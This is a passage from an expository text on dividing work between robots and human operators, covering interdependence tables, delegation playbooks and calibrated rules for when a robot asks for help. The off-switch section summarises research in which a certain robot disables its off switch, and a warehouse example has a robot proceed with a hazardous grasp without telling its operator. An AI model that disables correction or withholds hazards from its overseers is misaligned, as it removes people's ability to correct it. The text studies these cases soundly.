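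Cummings wrote in 2014 that knowledge-based reasoning, and especially expertise, was still beyond computers. To show how immature machine learning was, she cited an image-recognition program that was 15.8% accurate. She restated her framework for autonomous systems in *Informing Autonomous System Design* (2018). Her claim about reasoning no longer holds. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which had no ready procedure for solving them. Language models can also break a robot's job into sub-tasks, and driverless taxis carry passengers in ordinary traffic.

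Cummings's conditions for automating a skill, reliable sensors and low uncertainty, still matter. The drilling robot that Chen and colleagues tested succeeded far less often with half its view blocked, and a robot can't tell a safe scene from a dangerous one if both give it the same information, however well it reasons. Better reasoning can help a robot use the sensors it has, for instance by letting it notice when one instrument contradicts the others, so the sensors it needs depend partly on how well it reasons.

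High uncertainty alone, however, does not justify giving a decision to the operator. If she sees only the robot's blurred camera picture, she faces much the same uncertainty as the robot. She can help if she interprets the picture better or has another source of information. AI is reducing her advantage in interpretation, and whether she has information the robot lacks depends on which sources designers connect to it. In the case of the leaking pipe, the best reason to let the operator choose the valve may be that she can telephone the maintenance crew and ask which valves they have already closed.

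## Designing for joint work instead of a clean split

In the leaking-pipe example, the operator chose the valve and the robot closed it. But the robot could help her choose by recording which pipe is hissing, and she could help it close the valve by warning it that the handle sticks. A plan that only assigns each decision to one of them leaves out this help. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that the most important tasks in collaborative work are joint ones. They want designers to ask how the robot and the operator can support each other in each sub-task, instead of which of them should be responsible for it.

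Johnson and colleagues use "capacity" for everything a party needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills and resources such as battery power. Interdependence is "hard" if the work cannot go ahead without the other party, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds has to move a heavier load. It is "soft" if help, such as a warning or a progress report, is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable. They say, from their own observation and without measurements, that good teams often differ from great ones in how well they manage soft interdependence.

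### The interdependence table

Their main tool is a table that extends ordinary task analysis. The designer fills it in as follows:

1. Break the job into sub-tasks, as in hierarchical task analysis.
2. List the capacities each sub-task requires, such as sensing an object, interpreting it, making a decision or moving an arm.
3. List the possible teams. With one robot and one operator there are two, because either can perform the sub-task while the other supports.
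4. Rate each party's capacity to perform and, separately, its capacity to support.
5. Choose which kinds of support to build, and work out what each party must be able to see, predict and influence.

The ratings use four colours, which mean different things for the performer and the supporter:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Can make the work more efficient |
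| Yellow | Can do it, but not fully reliably | Can make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must help for the work to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The interdependence table differs from the Fitts list because it rates support separately from performance. Suppose a robot recognises coffee mugs most of the time and a person nearly always does. Under the Fitts list, the person would do the recognition. In the interdependence table, the robot is yellow as a performer and the person is yellow as a supporter, so the designer may let the robot find the mugs and have the person check the doubtful ones.

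The last step produces three kinds of requirement. **Observability** means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and of the other's knowledge of the task and its surroundings. **Predictability** means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to rely on them. **Directability** means each can influence the other's actions by a command, suggestion or warning.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from a 2001 thesis by T. W. Fong. The robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one, such as a patch of grass. For a person to help, she has to see the obstacle (observability), the robot has to ask reliably before it goes on (predictability), and her answer has to change what it does (directability). Fong met all three requirements by having the robot send a picture and a yes-or-no question to her handheld computer.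 If she took too long to answer, the robot decided for itself.

### Picking up a hose

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulation contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, Atlas, which had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and attach a hose to a tap. To encourage autonomy, DARPA delayed all communication by at least half a second and rewarded teams for sending little data. The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which included several of the paper's authors, sent more data so that its operator could help, and accepted the penalty.

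These are some of the capacities needed to pick up the hose, with the knowledge that had to pass between robot and operator:

| Capacity | Robot | Operator | Robot to operator | Operator to robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing while it steps | Can do it | Cannot help, because of the delay | Nothing needed for balance | Nothing needed for balance |
| Recognising the hose | Cannot do it | Can do it | Video and laser measurements | The hose's position and orientation |
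| Positioning the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Which arm positions it can reach | A corrected hose position or arm position |
| Checking the grip | Cannot do it | Can do it | The positions of its hand and the hose | Whether to continue, adjust or retry |

The operator marked the hose by dragging a virtual copy of it onto the robot's three-dimensional model of the scene. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the copy moved away from the real hose on the screen, so she could see the error and correct it in the same view by dragging the copy back. She could also look at the model from any angle, which she needed to do to check the grip because the robot's hand hid the hose from its camera.

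The team first tried to automate the grasp and lift with a recorded script. The script often failed because the robot could not check its grip and the operator had no chance to. Letting her approve each step wasn't enough, since any failure still meant recording a new script. The final version let her see the next action and change, repeat or skip it.

Over five hose runs, the team used 50 scripts, and half of them ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused the scripts nine times and corrected seven actions. Eight scripts failed, but the team recovered every time by retrying or using another method. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm. The other 1% controlled single joints, and without that option the team would have failed three of the five runs. A designer who kept only the best method for each sub-task would probably have removed single-joint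 control.

Twenty-six teams from eight countries took part. IHMC won with 52 of 60 points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39. IHMC's robot fell 12 times, so the team's success depended more on recovering well than on performing flawlessly.

*Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team finished first or second in all three phases, including the later ones with real robots. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects* reports that the 2015 final had 23 teams and eight tasks, and that only three robots completed all eight within the hour. IHMC came second with a system that let the operator take control when the robot seemed stuck, according to The Robot Report, a robotics news site.

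These rankings are weak evidence for the method, because the teams also differed in their walking software, operators and preparation. Other teams combined human and robot control without the interdependence table. Carnegie Mellon's team came third with a similar approach, and its leader told an interviewer that the robot and the human each did what they were good at, which is close to the Fitts list. The record of the hose runs is more informative, because it shows how often the operator had to step in and what would have happened without a backup method.

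Planning for joint work can also create new sub-tasks. Avram, Baraldo and Valente (2022), in *Generalized Behavior Framework for Mobile Robots Teaming With Humans in Harsh Environments*, consider a damaged wind-turbine blade that a worker would normally reach by rope. They estimate the risk of each sub-task as

*R* = *C* × (*p* + Σ Δ*p*),

where *C* is the severity of an accident from 0 to 5, *p* is its usual probability, and each Δ*p* is an increase due to present conditions. For a worker who might swing into the blade, *C* is 3 and *p* is 0.05. A nervous worker adds 0.10 and strong wind 0.05, so *R* = 3 × 0.20 = 0.6, up from 0.15 on a normal day. The robot therefore becomes a candidate for the repair, but it cannot climb the tower or hang the rope. In the new plan, the worker hoists the robot and fixes it to the blade with the help of pictures from its camera. Neither sub-task exists when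 a person does the whole job. The numbers are illustrative, and Avram and colleagues had not yet tested the plan on a turbine.

### Instructions at any level of detail

In the hose task, the operator could let a script run or move a single joint. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) proposes a general way to offer such a choice, which it compares to a sports team's playbook. A coach can call a play by name because the players already know what it involves. Similarly, an operator can give a machine a brief instruction if they share a task tree, and she can go further down the tree whenever she wants to specify more.

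Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, distinguishes five kinds of instruction. The table applies them to the robot at the leaking pipe:

| What the operator gives | Example | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Stop the leak | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot |
| A plan | Close valve 12, then valve 14 | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
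| Something to avoid | Stay out of the flooded room | Avoid it, or report that it cannot |
| Something to include | Photograph each valve first | Do it, or report that it cannot |
| A policy | Keeping the pumps running matters more than speed | Choose the actions that score best under the policy |

Whether the operator should give the robot a goal or a plan depends on who knows more about how to reach the goal. If she has learned from the maintenance crew that valve 13 is broken, she should give a plan or at least rule out that valve. If the robot has better information about the pipes, a goal leaves it free to use that information.

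Miller's group built a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft. An operator who chooses the play "Airfield Denial" must also give a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The shared task tree already divides the mission into an approach, an attack and a return. She can let the software plan the rest, or open the approach step and choose whether the aircraft fly in formation. As few as five selections can produce a complete plan, and the software reports a problem if, for instance, the target is too far away for the fuel on board. The prototype handled plans and things to include, but not the other three kinds of instruction.

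Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision*, tested a simple playbook in three experiments. People supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using ready-made plays, manual waypoints or both. The flexible interface improved performance, but a short game with fixed rules suits a playbook better than a damaged reactor does.

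Experts also preferred a mixed design for an uncrewed naval vessel. *Designing by Degree* (2026) describes how they compared delegating tasks throughout, delegating goals throughout, and using different levels of automation at different stages of a decision. They judged the mixed design closest to operational, regulatory and technical reality.

### Assigning each sub-goal in advance

An operator who can step in anywhere has to keep deciding whether she should. Small, Lee and Mann (2018), in *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control*, remove that decision by settling the division before work starts. A manager or robot specialist breaks the job into a tree of goals and marks each one with one of four levels:

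- H: the human controls everything.
- H/A: the human controls the robot with some automatic assistance.
- A/H: the robot controls its movements with high-level help, such as waypoints from the human.
- A: the robot controls everything.

When the robot's sensors detect that it has reached a goal, the software switches to the level marked for the next one. Everyone knows in advance who will do what, so operators can plan their breaks.

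Small and colleagues had 20 people use a small wheeled robot to reach and close four valves. Each participant used direct remote control and three versions of the new system. One version kept the human in full control but tracked progress automatically, and another had the robot do everything. In the mixed version, the human set waypoints and lined the robot up with the valve, and the robot then closed it alone.

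| Mode | Failures out of 80 valves | Average time per valve | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct remote control | 0 | 236.4 s | 46.4 |
| Human control with progress tracking | 1 | 180.4 s | 40.2 |
| Mixed control | 12 | 174.0 s | 37.7 |
| Full automation | 15 | 104.7 s | 22.0 |

Tracking alone saved 56 seconds per valve, although the human still did all the driving and gripping. The robot measured the strain on its wrist and could report when a valve had closed, while operators using direct remote control had to keep testing the valve until they were satisfied it was closed. Giving the robot the waypoint driving and valve closing as well saved only another 6 seconds and caused 11 more failures. In this experiment, sending the operator one useful fact worked better than taking decisions away from her. A better robot might reverse that result, since many of the failures happened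 because errors built up in this robot's map until it got lost, and it had no way to recover.

Over half of the participants enjoyed human control with tracking the most. Only full automation significantly reduced workload compared with each of the other modes, but people liked it least. Some found it frustrating to watch the robot struggle when they could not intervene.

The mixed version's switching rule also caused a problem. As soon as the camera detected the valve, the software counted the alignment goal as complete and locked the operator out, even if she thought the robot was badly placed. Some participants hid the valve from the camera until they were happy with the position. The software registered only that the valve was visible, while the operator knew whether the robot was well placed to grip it. Small and colleagues suggest making the operator's approval one of the conditions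 for completing the goal, which would make the switch "directable" in the language of coactive design.

### The cost of working together

Preparing for joint work takes more analysis than dividing tasks. With *n* parties, each capacity has *n* possible performers, and each choice of performer needs *n* ratings, one for the performer and one for each possible supporter. A job with *k* capacities therefore needs *k* × *n*² ratings. If each of the 35 conditions for overtaking counted as one capacity, a vehicle and an operator would need 35 × 4 = 140 ratings, and three vehicles and two operators would need 35 × 25 = 875.

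Help also creates new needs. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a guide dog, which sees for its owner but relies on the owner to tell it where to go. A designer who adds a video link so that the operator can recognise a hose must then give the operator a way to tell the robot where the hose is, and revise the ratings. The table can also save work. IHMC's team had nine months to prepare and decided not to develop automatic hose recognition, because the operator could recognise the hose easily.

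A completed interdependence table may still miss problems of timing. IJtsma and Hargis (2025) point out in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* that design methods based on static descriptions give little help with how coordination develops during the work. For example, the table can show that an operator is able to check a grip, but not that two robots will need her to do so at the same time.

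Communication also takes time, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly address the overhead of joint activity. Their team was still the third fastest of the nine in the published results. In the valve experiment, however, the robot under mixed control lost time waiting for waypoints. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, adds that a machine usually cannot save people mental effort if they have to follow everything it does and why. He would let the operator's instructions determine what the machine reports. For example, a robot told to avoid a flooded room should report when it cannot avoid it, but need not describe every turn it makes on dry ground.

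### Who may act and who answers for it

Shared work can also make it unclear who is responsible for a sub-task. If the operator marks the hose in the wrong place and the robot then grips badly, both contributed to the failure. The playbook leaves overall responsibility with the supervisor, and Assigned Responsibility sets out each party's duties in advance, but neither shows how much extra work the responsible person takes on.

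Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014), in *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, developed measures to expose such problems, for use in computer models, realistic simulators or real operations. They cover eight issues, including these:

| Issue | Example with the valve robot |
|---|---|
| Workload | The operator has to set waypoints for three robots at once |
| Stability of the work | Urgent tasks reach her without warning |
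| Mismatch of responsibility and authority | The robot closes a valve, and she answers for the result |
| Incoherent division | She lines up the gripper but cannot choose when to grip |
| Interruptions by automation | The robot asks for a waypoint while she is talking to the crew |
| Limits of the automation | The robot works in steam that its sensors cannot see through |

A mismatch between authority (who carries out a task) and responsibility (who is accountable for the outcome) creates extra work, because the accountable party has to find out how the task went and may have to watch it and step in. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) counted this work in a simulation of three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The simulation combined five ways to divide authority between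 the flight crews and an air traffic controller with five ways to divide responsibility.

Across the 25 combinations, the total demands on a crew or controller depended more on what they were responsible for than on what they did. The tasks themselves required the most exchange of information when the aircraft and the ground shared them about equally. A party that did everything did not need to ask for information from another party's work.

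The simulation software added a monitoring action whenever responsibility and authority differed, and the simulated people worked without errors or delays, so the results do not show that people really monitor in this way. Still, the simulation draws attention to work that a simple list of tasks would leave out. Someone other than the robot is normally legally accountable for what it does, so every action it takes over can leave a person with something to check. If the operator has to watch the robot's whole attempt to close a valve, she may save little time by letting it try.

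### Teamwork requirements in 2026

If engineers want a robot to support its operator, they have to write that into its specification. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) sorted 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into categories, then checked the categories on another 448 requirements from 19 sources. They also marked the categories as led by the human, led by the robot or shared. Handling a failure can involve all three, since the robot normally detects the failure, the human chooses the response, and both carry it out.

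The requirements focus more on informing the human than on informing the robot. In the first collection, 35 concerned showing the robot's status to the human, but only 5 concerned giving the robot information about the human's status or priorities. Another 9 dealt with monitoring human performance. Five experts who reviewed the categories also noticed that the requirements covered little of what a robot should know about its teammate. The robot in the valve experiment lacked this kind of information when it took over from an operator who was not ready.

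Mavridou and colleagues also found few requirements for when normal work breaks down. The second collection had one on recovery from failure, three on starting or restarting the system, four on overriding it or shutting it down, and none on warning the operator when a decision aid can't handle a problem. The researchers call these gaps consistent, but the first collection had 11 on recovery and 11 on override and shutdown, so the shortage depends partly on which documents they chose. The number of requirements is also only a rough guide to their quality, because one precise rule about who takes over after a failure may be more useful than ten vague ones.

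## Letting the robot decide when to ask

A designer who assigns each sub-task in advance has to guess whether the operator or the robot will know more when it comes up, and that can change within minutes. At the leaking pipe, the robot may read the valve numbers better than its operator until steam fogs its camera. The operator may know which valves are closed until the maintenance crew opens one without telling her. The designer can't foresee all such changes. Chen and colleagues found that their drilling robot did better alone than in the divided mode when a quarter of its view was blocked, but worse when half was blocked.

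The robot can instead decide while working whether to act or ask, as driverless taxis do when they send a question to remote staff. Its controller then needs a rule for when a question is worth asking.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the robot is about to close a valve. Closing the right one brings a benefit of 10, closing the wrong one costs 20, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot has the right valve with probability 0.7, acting alone is worth

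0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1.

Asking the operator costs 2, for the delay and her attention. If she never makes a mistake, she approves the right valve and refuses the wrong one, so asking is worth

0.7 × 10 − 2 = +5.

Real operators do make mistakes. If she wrongly refuses or wrongly approves at a rate *e*, asking is worth

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 20 − 2 = 5 − 13*e*.

Asking is better than acting alone only when 5 − 13*e* is more than 1, which means *e* must be below 4/13, or about 0.31. An operator who is right two times out of three has an *e* of about 0.33, so the robot does better acting alone.

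The best choice also depends on how sure the robot is:

| Probability that the valve is right | Acting alone | Asking a faultless operator | Asking one who errs 10% of the time | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −17 | −1 | −2.9 | Do nothing |
| 0.30 | −11 | +1 | −0.7 | Ask only a faultless operator |
| 0.70 | +1 | +5 | +3.7 | Ask |
| 0.95 | +8.5 | +7.5 | +6.5 | Act alone |

If the operator never makes mistakes, the robot should ask whenever the probability is between 0.2 and 0.9. If the operator errs 10% of the time, the range shrinks to between about 0.36 and 0.84.

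The rule works only if the robot's probability is accurate. A robot that estimates 0.95 when the true value is 0.7 will act alone and lose 4 points on average compared with asking a faultless operator. If it estimates 0.7 when the true value is 0.95, it asks needlessly and loses only 1. The penalty for asking is also hard to measure. Zilberstein mentions research on "bother cost", which counts how often or for how long a system asks for help, but the penalty is higher when the operator is busy rescuing another robot.

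### The off-switch game

The valve robot is unsure about a fact, but a robot may also be unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but does not know how much a certain action is worth to her, which she does know. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

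Let *U* be the value of the action to her, and *π*(*U*) the probability that she allows it. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two choices, is

Δ = E[*π*(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. A person who makes no mistakes allows the action exactly when *U* is positive. In that case, Δ is the smaller of two amounts: what the good cases contribute on average, and what the bad cases would cost on average. For the valve, these are 0.7 × 10 = 7 and 0.3 × 20 = 6, so Δ is 6. Asking is free in this game. Subtracting the cost of 2 leaves 4, which is the difference between +5 and +1 in the calculation above.

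Δ, the robot's expected gain from letting the person decide, is never negative if she makes no mistakes, because she then stops the robot only when stopping is better. The gain is zero if the robot is already certain what she wants. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working as long as it thinks it might be wrong.

Human error weakens this reason. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², then

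Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

*π*′(*U*) measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the real value of the action, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the expected loss from her interventions if she made them at random. When the robot is nearly certain and the person is unreliable, Δ becomes negative and the robot does better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. The car knows where it should go, and the child cannot judge how well it is driving, so the car should not offer the child an off switch.

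Later work removes some of the simplifications. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any robot belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is only partly rational, a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot becomes less useful if its designer makes it extremely unsure so that it always asks. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and excess uncertainty does more harm when it has many actions to choose from. *The Oversight Game* (2025) has the robot learn when to act and when to ask, so its willingness to defer comes from the rewards it receives in training, which the designer has to choose well.

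### When the robot sees what the person cannot

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters, but a robot inside a reactor building may see things its operator can't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when each party has some information the other lacks.

In their example, a software assistant has some code that should delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the older ("legacy") or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

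| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **User has version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **User has version 2.0** | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. With version 1.0, running the code would be worth −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it would be worth +2 on average, so she agrees. The overall average is (−1 + 5) / 4 = +1.

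The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from a question that the code is modern, so she agrees only if she has version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = +1.75, even though the assistant sometimes runs code that does nothing. The best policy is therefore for the assistant to act without asking in some cases, although the user is perfectly rational and asking has no penalty.

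Garber and colleagues also prove that if one party knows everything the other knows, that party can make the decision alone without any loss. If one party can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can decide. In the example, if the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user would run only matching code, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = +2. This is higher than the average from any rule about when to ask.

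Between these cases, the effects are harder to predict. More information or communication never lowers the best average result, but under the best policy the robot can ask less often when the human has more information or when the two can share a short message. How often a robot asks is therefore a poor measure of how well decisions are divided.

A robot may also fail to ask when it should. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grasp of an item on a top shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator on the floor cannot see this. The grasp is worth +430 to her if the rack is sound and −840 if it is not. She puts the probability of a hazard at 0.3, so for her the grasp is worth

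0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49,

and she would approve it. Asking costs 100. Since the robot predicts that she will approve anyway, a question would only add that cost, so it goes ahead with the dangerous grasp.

The failure disappears if the operator and robot both understand that the robot asks only when it knows of a hazard. The operator then treats the question as a warning and stops the grasp. Tong calculates that this arrangement is worth 96 more per decision, on average, than letting the robot always act. Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn what the questions mean, or learn about the hazard from the results of earlier grasps, which in a warehouse could include shelves falling. The robot in this model can only act or ask, but a real one could usually report the broken bracket. Even so, "May I continue?" is a bad question if it leaves out the robot's particular reason for asking.

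### Planning for the handover

A person needs time to respond, and the robot has to stay safe until she does. Zilberstein distinguishes robots that plan for human help from those that don't. A vacuum cleaner that has to clean two floors but cannot climb stairs may stop after the first if it doesn't plan for help. If it does, it can text its owner to ask her to carry it upstairs. Zilberstein calls a system that plans for help "strong" if it always stays in a safe state, from which it can still reach its goal, even when the person responds late or makes a mistake. This guarantee depends on how accurately the robot models her, and it fails if she never responds.

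Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, turn this into a planning method for a car that can drive itself only on some roads. An ordinary route planner keeps track of where the car is. Theirs also keeps track of who is in control, and each step of the plan specifies who should be in control next. Let *s* be the car's position, *c* the party in control, *a* the action, and *ĉ* the party who should take over. The probability of ending up at position *s*′ with party *c*′ in control is then

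*P*(*s*′, *c*′) = *T*_c(*s*′ given *s* and *a*) × *ρ*(*c*′ given *s*, *c* and *ĉ*).

*T*_c describes how the car moves when *c* is driving, and *ρ* describes how likely a handover is to succeed. Under *ρ*, control stays with the current driver if nobody tries to transfer it.

Suppose the shortest route takes 20 minutes but includes a road that the car can't drive alone, and another route takes 22 minutes and needs no human. If a handover succeeds 90% of the time and a failed one adds 15 minutes at the roadside, the short route takes 20 + 0.1 × 15 = 21.5 minutes on average, so the planner chooses it. If the driver is drowsy and only half the handovers succeed, the average rises to 27.5 minutes and the planner chooses the 22-minute route.

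A separate program manages the handover from second to second. It tracks the time left, the last message to the driver, and a rough estimate of her state from sensors that watch her. At each moment it can send a more insistent message or abandon the handover, in which case the car pulls over. The planner's values for *ρ* come from how often this program succeeds in various conditions.

The car has to ask for help early. Zilberstein cites a finding that drivers who have not looked across a curve about 5 to 8 seconds before they reach it fail to slow down enough. A request three seconds before the curve therefore comes too late, even if the driver takes the wheel at once. Wray and colleagues assume that the car can always give up safely, which may not be true on a narrow bridge. They present the model and a simulator, but no trial with drivers.

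### Learning when help is needed

A planner needs to know which situations the robot can handle, but the robot's designers may not know this in advance. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich et al., 2020) describes a system that can work at several levels of autonomy and learns from a human authority's feedback which level suits each situation. For example, a delivery robot might start by asking for approval at every door and learn that people always approve light doors but often take over at heavy ones.

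The system combines models of the task, the robot's permitted levels of autonomy, and the human's responses. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), every state in the resulting plan includes the current level of autonomy, and every action includes the level at which the robot will carry it out. The planner then searches for the most efficient way to reach the goal using only the levels permitted in each situation.

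The robot also has to try higher levels of autonomy to learn whether it can handle them, which could be dangerous. Basich and colleagues introduce a rule, gated exploration, that lets it do this safely while a human authority is present. They prove that under standard assumptions the system eventually settles at the right level, whatever it assumed at first about the human's feedback. In their tests it did so quickly in almost all situations, but they left experiments with people and a real vehicle to later work.

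This approach depends on feedback that reflects how well the robot works. If a tired supervisor approves everything, the robot will learn that it needs no approval. The robot can also only learn to distinguish situations that its model represents differently. If the model records a door's colour but not its weight, the robot may learn to ask for help at red doors rather than heavy ones.

### Asking when several actions remain plausible

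A robot that takes spoken instructions meets many situations for the first time, so it cannot learn from experience in each one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo for robots that plan with a language model. In their example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot proceeds as follows:

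1. The language model lists four possible next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a score for how likely it is to be right.
3. The program keeps every option that scores above a threshold.
4. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from a technique called conformal prediction. The designers collect *N* example situations and label the right answer in each. For every example, they calculate 1 minus the model's score for the right answer, which is large when the model did badly. They sort these numbers from smallest to largest and take the number *q* at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up to a whole number, where *ε* is the error rate they choose to accept. The program then keeps all options that score at least 1 − *q*.

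With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, the position is 401 × 0.85, which rounds up to 341. Suppose the 341st number is 0.8, so that the threshold is 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.3, both stay and the robot asks. If they score 0.9 and 0.05, the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave. In at least 85% of new situations, the right answer will be among the options that stay. (Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly lower than this, which keeps more options, to allow for an unlucky choice of examples.)

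The guarantee holds even if the language model is overconfident, because the threshold accounts for the model's errors on the examples. With a worse model, more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. In the experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same range as the examples, so a robot calibrated in kitchens has no guarantee in a workshop. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly, although the valve calculation shows how much depends on her error rate. Finally, the method counts every mistake equally. An error rate of 15% may be fine for choosing a cup but not for putting metal in a microwave, and the designer can lower the rate only by having the robot ask more questions.

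KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step the person chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop this assumption. Their robot generates several possible movements, uses a learned model of the world to predict the result of each, and has a model that handles both images and text describe the results in words. The same model then compares these descriptions with the instruction. One extra option says that none of the movements would work. After calibration, what is left determines what the robot does:

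| What is left | Meaning | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| One movement | The robot is confident | Carries it out |
| Several options | The instruction is ambiguous | Asks, for instance, "Did you want it on the left or right?" |
| Only "none of the above" | The robot cannot do the task yet | Asks a person to take over and show it how |

The robot learns from these demonstrations, so it should need fewer over time. A spoken answer takes the operator much less effort than a demonstration, so it matters that the robot can tell the two problems apart. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that did not calibrate the model.

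Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. Telling when these robots need help is harder, because uncertainty about the next small movement may not matter. There are many good ways to grasp a cup, for example, so a robot can be unsure which to use and still succeed. *INSIGHT* (2025) tracks the model's uncertainty over time and trains another network to recognise patterns that show the robot needs help. This worked best when people had labelled the training data in detail. Conformal prediction was useful mainly as a baseline, and *INSIGHT* calls for methods designed for long sequences of actions.

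*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also uses a calibrated threshold, but evaluates it on complete runs of the task. A threshold is good if a robot using it finishes the task often enough, however uncertain the robot was along the way. Evaluating complete runs also accounts for the way a small early error can put the robot in a worse position later. However, the designers have to run the whole task many times, with an expert available to help, instead of labelling single decisions.

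### Testing whether the robot could predict the human's choice

These robots measure how confident they are in their answers. Another method identifies situations in which the robot's sensors miss information that people use. *Shared Control Based on Extended Lipschitz Analysis With Application to Human-Superlimb Collaboration* (Song and Asada, 2023) presents this method for a wearable robot arm that helps people who have lost the use of one hand after a stroke. The person holds a fork in the working hand, and the robot holds the knife.

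The robot has to work out from the fork's position and force what the knife should do. Song and Asada recorded about an hour of eating from each of three healthy people who used both hands. They then looked for pairs of moments in which the sensor readings were almost the same but the person moved the knife very differently. In those moments the person was probably using information that the sensors missed. For two moments with readings *o*₁ and *o*₂ and knife movements *u*₁ and *u*₂, they calculate

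*q* = ‖*u*₁ − *u*₂‖ / ‖*o*₁ − *o*₂‖,

which is the difference between the movements divided by the difference between the readings. Each moment gets the highest *q* that it reaches with any other moment in the data. If two readings differ by 0.1 and the movements by 1.5, *q* is 15. If the movements differ by only 0.4, *q* is 4.

The designers then choose a limit. The robot controls the knife in situations below the limit, and the person controls it directly in those above. With a limit of 8.5, the robot handled 90% of the recorded moments and the person 10%. A lower limit gives the person a larger share of the moments.

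Song and Asada look for a missing variable that would make a situation predictable before handing it to the person. They divide the meal into phases and have the robot estimate the current one, since the same fork position may call for cutting in one phase and waiting in another. They leave only the situations that remain unpredictable to the person. This is close to the Knowledge of Preconditions principle, but it allows for degrees of knowledge, because two situations can look nearly the same to the robot.

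A high *q* can occur even when the robot lacks nothing important, because people sometimes vary what they do for no particular reason. Someone might cut the left side of a potato first one day and the right side the next. The robot could safely choose either, but under the test it would leave the choice to the person. The robot may also lack something important when *q* is low, because the recordings may not include the rare moment when the person would have acted differently.

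A robot may also need a person for reasons other than information. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, built a software agent that breaks a job into sub-tasks and calls on a person when it lacks the ability, information or authority it needs. In a study with 32 people who planned trips or wrote stories, this worked better than the usual arrangement, in which the person leads and calls on the AI. Trip planning also took less effort. A robot that asks only when it is unsure would miss the cases that require authority, because it can be sure of an action that it has no permission to take.

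### When the robot and the operator both want control

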